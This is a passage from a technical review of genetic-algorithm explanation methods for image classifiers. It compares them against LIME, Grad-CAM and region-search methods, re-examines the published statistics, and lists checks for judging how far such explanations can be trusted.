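A genetic algorithm that maximises f(S) has an advantage in a test that measures f(S). Adding Grad-CAM's top regions to E-LIME's starting population would even guarantee that E-LIME's final answer scores at least as high as Grad-CAM's on every picture, because E-LIME keeps a copy of the best string it has scored.

A high f(S) is evidence that the regions are sufficient under the chosen fill. But a higher f(S) than Grad-CAM's doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful, because the fill may have contributed to the score. A more independent test would measure something the search did not optimise, such as f(U∖S), or f(S) with a different fill.

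### Genetic algorithms against LIME

Wang and colleagues compared E-LIME with LIME by eye on their four photographs, using ResNet. To match the two methods, they sensibly set LIME to show as many regions as E-LIME had selected. For the Samoyed, both methods showed the ears, eyes and body. For the Persian cat, E-LIME showed both ears and the right eye, while LIME showed the left eye, the nose and more of the background. Wang and colleagues conclude that E-LIME seems better for the cat because it shows more of the animal. But if ResNet relied on the background, showing more of the cat would make E-LIME's explanation worse.

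The table shows Nematzadeh and colleagues' results as normalised error against the expert outlines, averaged over three runs. The ranges for LIME cover two settings, one with as many masked images as EGAE used and one with as many as MOGAE used.

| Image | LIME | EGAE | MOGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf with black spot | 0.64–0.69 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Leaf with canker | 0.87–0.89 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Leaf with greening | 0.82–0.83 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
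| Healthy leaf | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Melanoma | 0.75–0.79 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.78–0.79 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Nevus | 0.69–0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The gaps are large, but LIME's settings probably explain part of them. On the skin images, Nematzadeh and colleagues allowed LIME to show all 100 regions and displayed every region with a positive score. Many irrelevant regions get slightly positive scores by chance, which clutters the display. MOGAE, by contrast, rewards small combinations and then crops the result. Showing only LIME's top five or ten regions would have made the comparison fairer.

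The result for the healthy leaf is also hard to interpret. The experts couldn't mark a particular healthy area, so the error presumably measures the distance from an outline of the whole leaf.

### Recomputing the statistics

Nematzadeh and colleagues tested the leaf results with a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each image and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. They report a statistic of 10.42 and a p-value of 0.0153. The errors in their table give these average ranks, where 1 is best:

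- LIME with EGAE's number of images: 3.625
- LIME with MOGAE's number of images: 3.375
- EGAE: 1.5
- MOGAE: 1.5

These ranks give a statistic of 9.92 and a p-value of about 0.019, so the overall result stays significant at the usual 5% level.

The follow-up pairwise comparison is a bigger problem. Nematzadeh and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which depends on the difference between two methods' average ranks. They report an almost significant p-value of 0.053 for EGAE against MOGAE, but the two methods have the same average rank, so the p-value should be 1. Rounding in the table can't explain the discrepancy, because the printed errors of EGAE and MOGAE differ on every leaf.

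Nematzadeh and colleagues also report significant differences between MOGAE and both LIME settings, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.042. But with four methods and four images, two average ranks must differ by about 2.35 to be significant at the 5% level. The largest difference is 2.125, so no two methods differ significantly. The claim of "complete superiority" over LIME therefore goes well beyond the evidence from four leaf images.

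The seven images together are stronger evidence, because both genetic methods had lower errors than both LIME settings on all of them. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all seven comparisons only about one time in 64. This calculation treats the images as a random sample, but the researchers chose the leaves partly because the network was confident about them. EGAE beat MOGAE on three images and lost on four, so there is no sign of a difference between them.

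### No test against Grad-CAM on a classifier

Neither the E-LIME paper nor the MOGAE paper tests its method against Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. Nematzadeh and colleagues describe Grad-CAM in detail but test only methods that don't need access to the network's internals. They had trained the leaf classifier themselves, so they could have run Grad-CAM with one forward and one backward pass per leaf image.

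Barreto and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with both methods, but only on models that relate images to text, so it is still an open question whether genetic search explains an image classifier better than Grad-CAM. The best available evidence comes from other methods that search over image regions.

### Region search on ImageNet

In the PhaseWin experiments, Gu and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 photographs that it had classified correctly, each divided into about 50 regions. They averaged the other methods' pixel scores over these regions so that every method ranked the same ones. The table shows results for ResNet-101 and for the transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.

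| Method | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion | ResNet insertion | ResNet deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| IGOS++ | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.65 | 0.28 | not applicable | not applicable |
| RISE | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| HSIC | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| PhaseWin | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
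| Greedy search | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. IGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask, and Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method designed for CLIP's transformers. HSIC hides parts of the image at random and measures the statistical dependence between each part's visibility and the output.

Greedy search and PhaseWin had the best scores in every column, with fewer model evaluations than RISE, which used 5,000 per photograph. Choosing each test based on earlier results evidently helps.

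Gradient saliency did badly on CLIP. Its deletion score was higher than its insertion score, so reversing its ranking would have improved both.

The comparison is partly circular because both searches optimise a score that combines f(S) with f(U∖S), the two quantities used to draw the curves. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which the searches don't optimise. It hides random sets of regions and measures how closely the fall in the output follows their total importance. On CLIP's transformer, integrated gradients and gradient saliency scored highest at 0.19, followed by greedy search and PhaseWin at 0.17, HSIC at 0.16 and RISE at 0.15. This measure isn't neutral either, since it assumes that the regions' scores can be added together, but the results show that the searches' large lead depends on the test.

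The TRACE experiments show the effect more directly, because TRACE maximises only f(S), which the insertion score measures, and ignores deletion. When Gu and colleagues started a greedy ranking from the combination TRACE found on CLIP's convolutional network, the insertion score improved from 0.668 to 0.685, but the deletion score worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. On ResNet-101, insertion improved from 0.841 to 0.848 while deletion worsened from 0.130 to 0.142.

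### Explaining mistakes

The searches' lead over RISE grew when the network was wrong. In the PhaseWin experiments, Gu and colleagues also took 2,000 misclassified photographs for each network and explained both the wrong answer and the correct class that the network had missed. These are the insertion scores for ResNet-101:

| Class to explain | RISE | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0.61 | 0.79 |
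| Wrong prediction | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Correct class the network missed | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that search is especially valuable for diagnosing failures. However, a strong search may be able to find fragments that raise the probability of almost any class. Running the same search for a class that is not in the photograph would test this. If it also scored well there, the results for missed classes would reflect the power of the search more than evidence in the picture.

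Gu and colleagues also tested TRACE on models that had wrongly answered whether an object was present in a picture. They checked whether showing a model only selected regions would correct its answer. A single combination of regions from TRACE corrected 94% of one model's mistakes and 96% of another's. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, which use the models' internals, corrected between 68% and 73%, even though they could succeed at any stage as the picture was revealed in the order they ranked its regions. But TRACE had already tried about 160 combinations to find one that raised the probability of the right answer.

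### ReX against black-box and gradient methods

The ReX experiments compare methods by the size of their explanations. The program turns each method's ranking into a sufficient set of pixels, just as it does for ReX. The table shows the average share of the picture these sets covered on ImageNet, followed by the insertion score, which is divided by the network's confidence on the full picture and can therefore exceed 1.

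| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3%, 1.11 | 16.9%, 0.69 | 2.9%, 0.88 |
| LIME | 6.5%, 0.99 | 22.5%, 0.73 | 4.9%, 0.82 |
| RISE | 10.3%, 0.89 | 33.6%, 0.60 | 6.2%, 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9%, 1.01 | 62.8%, 0.29 | 3.4%, 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6%, 0.53 | 47.1%, 0.48 | 34.1%, 0.50 |

ReX found the smallest explanations for all three networks, as expected, since it ranks image regions by testing which ones keep the label. Grad-CAM came close on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Grad-CAM failed on the transformer. LIME had the best insertion score there on all four collections of photographs, so a search over combinations doesn't always beat a linear model, even on a test that favours the search.

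These results show that methods that use only the network's outputs can match or beat methods that use its gradients. They also show how much the unit of deletion matters. In the ReX experiments, which deleted single pixels from ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had a much better deletion score than RISE on ResNet-50, 0.18 against 0.37. When Gu and colleagues deleted whole regions on ResNet-101, RISE did better, with 0.24 against 0.33. The networks and the scaling differ, but a likely reason for the reversal is that integrated gradients ranks scattered pixels highly. Deleting them damages the whole picture, which can destroy the prediction whether or not those pixels mattered most.

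### How far this carries over to genetic search

TRACE is the method most similar to a genetic algorithm in these experiments. Its results make it likely that E-LIME would beat RISE or gradient saliency on f(S) for the same number of regions, at least when the search and the test use the same fill.

The insertion and deletion scores of greedy search are less suited to E-LIME, because it doesn't rank its regions. A Pareto front doesn't provide a ranking either, since a larger set of regions on the front may not contain all the regions in a smaller one.

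A direct test would compare E-LIME's combination with the same number of top regions from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and greedy search. For each picture and method, it would measure f(S) and f(U∖S) under a fill that none of the methods had used. Once the explanations are ready, this needs only two model evaluations per method and picture, so testing a few hundred pictures would be practical.

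### What each family does best

| Family | Computation per picture | Access needed | Interactions captured | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | Internal layers and gradients | None tested | Coarse heat map |
| Integrated gradients | One gradient per step | Gradients for the input | Only along one path from the baseline to the picture | Score per pixel |
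| LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values | Often thousands of model evaluations | Probabilities | Averaged into separate scores | Score per region or pixel |
| Greedy search and PhaseWin | About 900 to 10,000 model evaluations | Probabilities | Those with regions already chosen | Ranking of regions |
| Genetic search | About 2,500 to 7,000 model evaluations | Probabilities | Any in the combinations it tests | One combination or a Pareto front |

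Grad-CAM is one of the best options for a quick look at a convolutional network. LIME is a reasonable choice when only probabilities are available and the user wants to see evidence both for and against a class. Genetic search is more useful for checking whether particular regions together are enough to produce the prediction, because it tests that directly.

A user with access to the network can also combine the methods by taking part of the genetic algorithm's starting population from a Grad-CAM map. If the search then finds a much smaller sufficient combination of regions, or one in a different part of the picture, the user learns something that the heat map did not show.

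## How far the explanations can be trusted

A genetic algorithm returns an explanation even when the search goes badly or the network behaves oddly on masked images. The explanation can mislead in several ways, but a user can test for most of them.

### When runs disagree

When Nematzadeh and colleagues ran MOGAE three times on the leaf with canker, it selected one of the two infected areas once and the other twice, and the last two runs also included some healthy tissue. The runs on the leaf with black spot varied similarly. Nematzadeh and colleagues suggest that 50 regions may allow many equally good combinations, and that the search may also have trouble converging. They concede that MOGAE's results, like those of EGAE and LIME, are not reproducible.

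If both areas explain the prediction equally well, the user should see both. If one run missed a better answer, the search needs more generations or a larger population. Comparing the runs' final combinations helps to tell these cases apart. If one run's answer has fewer regions and a higher f(S) than another's, the other run hadn't converged. For the canker leaf, one could also show the network each infected area alone. If it predicts canker both times, either area is enough for the prediction, and the two answers are a real tie.

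MOGAE's vote can also make runs disagree. If the front is split almost evenly between the two infected areas, an ordinary majority vote shows only one of them, and a small shift in the next run could show the other instead. MOGAE's preliminary search is unlikely to cause variation between runs, because it tests every combination of its coarse regions.

E-LIME's runs can also differ in the useless regions they happen to keep. Trimming these regions from each answer before comparing runs removes much of this noise. The comparison also needs a baseline, because two random combinations that each show half of the regions have a Jaccard coefficient of about 0.33. A score of 0.4 between two runs that each show half of the regions would be little better than chance.

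### Several explanations for one prediction

Real ties seem to be common. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 square patches and looked for minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of the neural network VGGNet's original confidence. They used beam search, which adds a patch to each of several combinations and keeps those that score highest. It found a sufficient combination of ten patches or fewer for about 80% of the photographs, while Grad-CAM's top ten patches were enough for only about 50%.

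The widest beam search found two or more combinations with no patch in common for about 18% of the photographs. When two combinations could share one patch, the figure rose to at least 31%. The paper's tables conflict, though. One lists two as the most common number of separate combinations, while the other shows that 79% of the photographs had only one.

Chockler and colleagues found more explanations with MultEX, which isn't restricted to a grid. MultEX ranks the pixels by responsibility, as ReX does, and places a circular window at random on the picture. It widens the window until the visible pixels alone produce the original label. If widening fails, it moves the window toward pixels with higher responsibility. It then trims the contents of each successful window and selects explanations that don't overlap.

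With ResNet-50 and the same 90% requirement, MultEX found at least two separate explanations for 48% of the ImageNet photographs, and the beam search of Shitole and colleagues did so for 30%. When explanations only had to preserve the predicted label, MultEX found at least two for about 92% of the photographs, so the number of explanations depends heavily on how much confidence they must preserve. Neither search is exhaustive, so some pictures may have more explanations than either found. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also reports several minimal sufficient sets for one picture, using SLIC regions as most genetic methods do.

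Seeing several explanations can help people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues tested this with structured attention graphs, which display several sufficient combinations of patches and show how the network's confidence falls when patches are removed. Participants saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and judged which one the network would classify with more confidence. A later paper from the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while heat maps such as Grad-CAM's made no significant difference. But the graphs had an advantage because they showed the network's confidence on partly hidden pictures, which is close to what participants had to predict.

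A genetic algorithm should therefore return several explanations when it can find them. An additional explanation may also expose a fault, as the tennis player's shorts did. One approach is to hide the regions of the first explanation permanently and search again, repeating this until no combination of the remaining regions keeps the label. Each search takes a full run, and the approach can miss explanations. Suppose regions A and B are enough to keep the label, and so are A and C, and B and D. If the first run finds A and B, the second has only C and D left and finds nothing. If the first run had found A and C instead, the second could have found B and D.

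Saving every string that keeps the label during the search would take less computation. E-LIME scores thousands of strings and returns only one. The program could trim the best of the other saved strings and display a few that overlap little. Only the trimming would need new model evaluations.

### Confidence above the original

The network assigned higher confidence to E-LIME's masked images than to the full photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the search removing misleading features, which does sometimes happen. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, showing only a sufficient and decisive set of pixels raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.757. When they hid those pixels instead, the network classified the rest of the picture as a toilet seat, so the rest seems to have supported a rival class.

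A user can check for this by looking at which classes lose probability when only the explanation is visible. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the 0.157 gain for "washbasin" came from other classes. If much of it came from "toilet seat", the search probably removed a real distraction.

The search may instead have found a masked image that the network happens to misjudge. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that such errors can be extreme when an evolutionary algorithm creates images from scratch. Their fitness function, much like E-LIME's, was the network's score for a class. The algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce patterns like television static that a network for reading handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

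AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, was harder to fool in this way. When the algorithm changed each pixel separately, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22% after 20,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, although people couldn't recognise the images.

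A search over regions makes only 100 yes-or-no choices, and every pixel it shows comes from the photograph and stays in its original place. This leaves much less freedom than setting each pixel of Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet pictures separately, which meant choosing 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. But a restricted search can still fool a network, since the regular patterns fooled AlexNet more often than freely chosen pixels did. A search over regions can still arrange the fill into patterns or silhouettes that the network responds to.

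Filling the hidden regions differently or moving the edges of the visible regions by a few pixels is a good test of a suspicious rise in confidence. If the rise disappears after either change, it probably depended on the particular mask. Testing the masked image on a second network is less conclusive, because some of the images from Nguyen and colleagues fooled two networks at once. MOXIE's objectives do not reward such rises.

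### Regions that make no sense to people

Sometimes a sufficient set contains nothing that a person would recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. At each step they removed the pixels whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the photograph remained. One network, ResNet18, classified 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs, and was slightly more confident on average about the fragments. Four people who classified a sample of the fragments got 19% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

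Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels where people see none. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, these pixels mainly showed the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

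A strange explanation like this may accurately describe a flawed model. To show that the fragments contain real patterns, Carter and colleagues trained new ResNet18 networks on only fragments. These networks correctly classified 95.0% of fragments from unseen photographs. However, the original network had determined which pixels to keep, so their positions alone may have revealed its prediction. Training a network on fragments with every remaining pixel painted white would show how much of the accuracy came from the positions.

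Three other networks, including a separately trained ResNet18, classified only 26% to 29% of the first network's fragments correctly. A sufficient set can therefore describe one network well without showing what identifies the object in general.

Some strange sets come from the procedure rather than the model. For a smaller network, ResNet20, the remaining pixels clustered along the bottom of the picture because of how the procedure broke ties between pixels. New photographs can help separate such artefacts from faults in the model. For example, if a player's shorts are enough for the network to predict "racket", the user can test photographs of players in shorts without a racket. If the network often predicts "racket" anyway, the explanation has revealed a real fault.

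Searching over whole regions makes strange explanations less likely, but it can also hide a network's reliance on scattered pixels. No combination of 100 regions can isolate a scattered 5% of the pixels. If a network relies on a few odd pixels in a bird's head, the search may return the whole head, which looks like a sensible explanation.

The size of a sufficient set isn't a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong, either. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite in a comparison that included newer architectures.

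Carter and colleagues reduced overinterpretation by averaging several networks, or by hiding a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. Hiding pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. Sufficient sets also became larger, which Carter and colleagues consider an improvement because people recognise larger sets more easily. These remedies change the model, so the user has to explain its predictions again.

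### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past examples to attach a guarantee to new results. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry apply it to attribution scores. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sets aside some calibration pictures. For each picture, the method finds the highest cut-off at which the features scoring above it still produce the original prediction. If ε is 10%, it then chooses a single cut-off low enough for about 90% of the calibration pictures and applies it to new ones.

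With 99 calibration pictures, for example, one can list their cut-offs from highest to lowest and use the 90th. A new picture's cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions in this list, so it has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the 90th. The formula printed in the paper selects the 89th instead, which gives an 89% chance. The shortfall is at most 1/(k + 1) for k calibration pictures, so it hardly matters when k is large.

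Alkhatib and Lowry's theorem says that the probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the prediction is at most ε, assuming the new picture and the calibration pictures are independent draws from the same source. This probability is an average over pictures. If ε is 10%, the method could succeed on every easy picture and fail on every hard one, as long as hard pictures make up no more than 10% of the total. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) argues that explaining individual predictions calls for a stronger guarantee that holds for every fixed input.

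The guarantee also applies only to the fill used in calibration. Alkhatib and Lowry describe their explanations as sufficient regardless of what the excluded features contain, but they test only one fixed fill. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of an explanation either. If the attribution scores are poor, the method may have to include nearly the whole image.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't ensure that the network keeps its prediction. A cut-off below the picture's own reveals extra features, and extra pixels can change the label, as they did when the network relabelled the ladybug as a newt. One could fix this by recording, for each calibration picture, the highest cut-off such that the network keeps the label at that cut-off and all lower ones. The shared cut-off would then preserve the label with the stated probability, but calibration would take more model evaluations to test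 the lower cut-offs.

A genetic algorithm has already run its final combination of regions through the network, so the user doesn't need a statistical guarantee that the label stays the same under the fill used in the search. A guarantee would be more useful for something the search didn't test, such as whether the label also stays the same under a randomly chosen fill. To get that guarantee, the user would have to run the full search on every calibration picture. For 99 pictures, E-LIME would need about 505,000 model evaluations, which would take about 84 minutes at 100 per second.

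Calibrating on ordinary photographs wouldn't work, because the search selects unusual inputs. *CONFEX* (2025) describes this problem for counterfactuals. The search can return inputs that don't resemble a random draw from the calibration data, and the usual guarantee then fails.

### Checks to run on an explanation

The table lists checks for an E-LIME explanation that shows 12 of 100 regions.

| Check | Extra model evaluations | Result that needs attention |
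|---|---|---|
| Try six other fills | 6 | The label changes |
| Hide each of the 12 regions in turn, with the rest of the picture already hidden | 12 | The label survives |
| Hide all 12 regions in the full picture | 1 | The label survives |
| Show 100 random combinations of 12 regions | 100 | Many of them keep the label |
| Search on a different division of the picture | 5,100 | The explanation moves elsewhere |
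| Repeat the search with four new random seeds | 20,400 | The runs disagree |
| Randomise the network's weights and search again | 5,100 | The explanation stays much the same |

The first four checks take 119 model evaluations, or just over a second at 100 per second, so there is little reason to skip them. They assume that nobody has tampered with the picture. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz showed in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (2025) that altered inputs can distort explanations.

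Confidence can fall abruptly as an explanation is trimmed, so even small regions are worth testing. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, classified 32-pixel-wide images from square patches of different sizes. When they shrank the patch two pixels at a time, confidence fell by more than 0.5 in a single step for 3,492 of 5,000 images. However, they trained a separate network for each patch size, so some of the drops may reflect differences between networks.

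If the label survives when all 12 regions are hidden, the user can look for a second explanation in the rest of the picture.

Comparing the chosen regions with random combinations of the same size shows whether they are special. If none of the 100 random combinations keeps the label, probably fewer than 3% of all combinations of that size would. But random regions tend to be scattered, so an explanation made of neighbouring regions might do better partly because of its shape. Random groups of connected regions would be a fairer comparison.

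Randomising the network's weights erases what it learned. Its probabilities may then barely differ between masked images, but the search still returns a combination of regions because every tournament has a winner. That combination should overlap with the original explanation no more than expected by chance. If it overlaps much more, the original explanation may depend more on the image, its division into regions or the search settings than on what the network learned.
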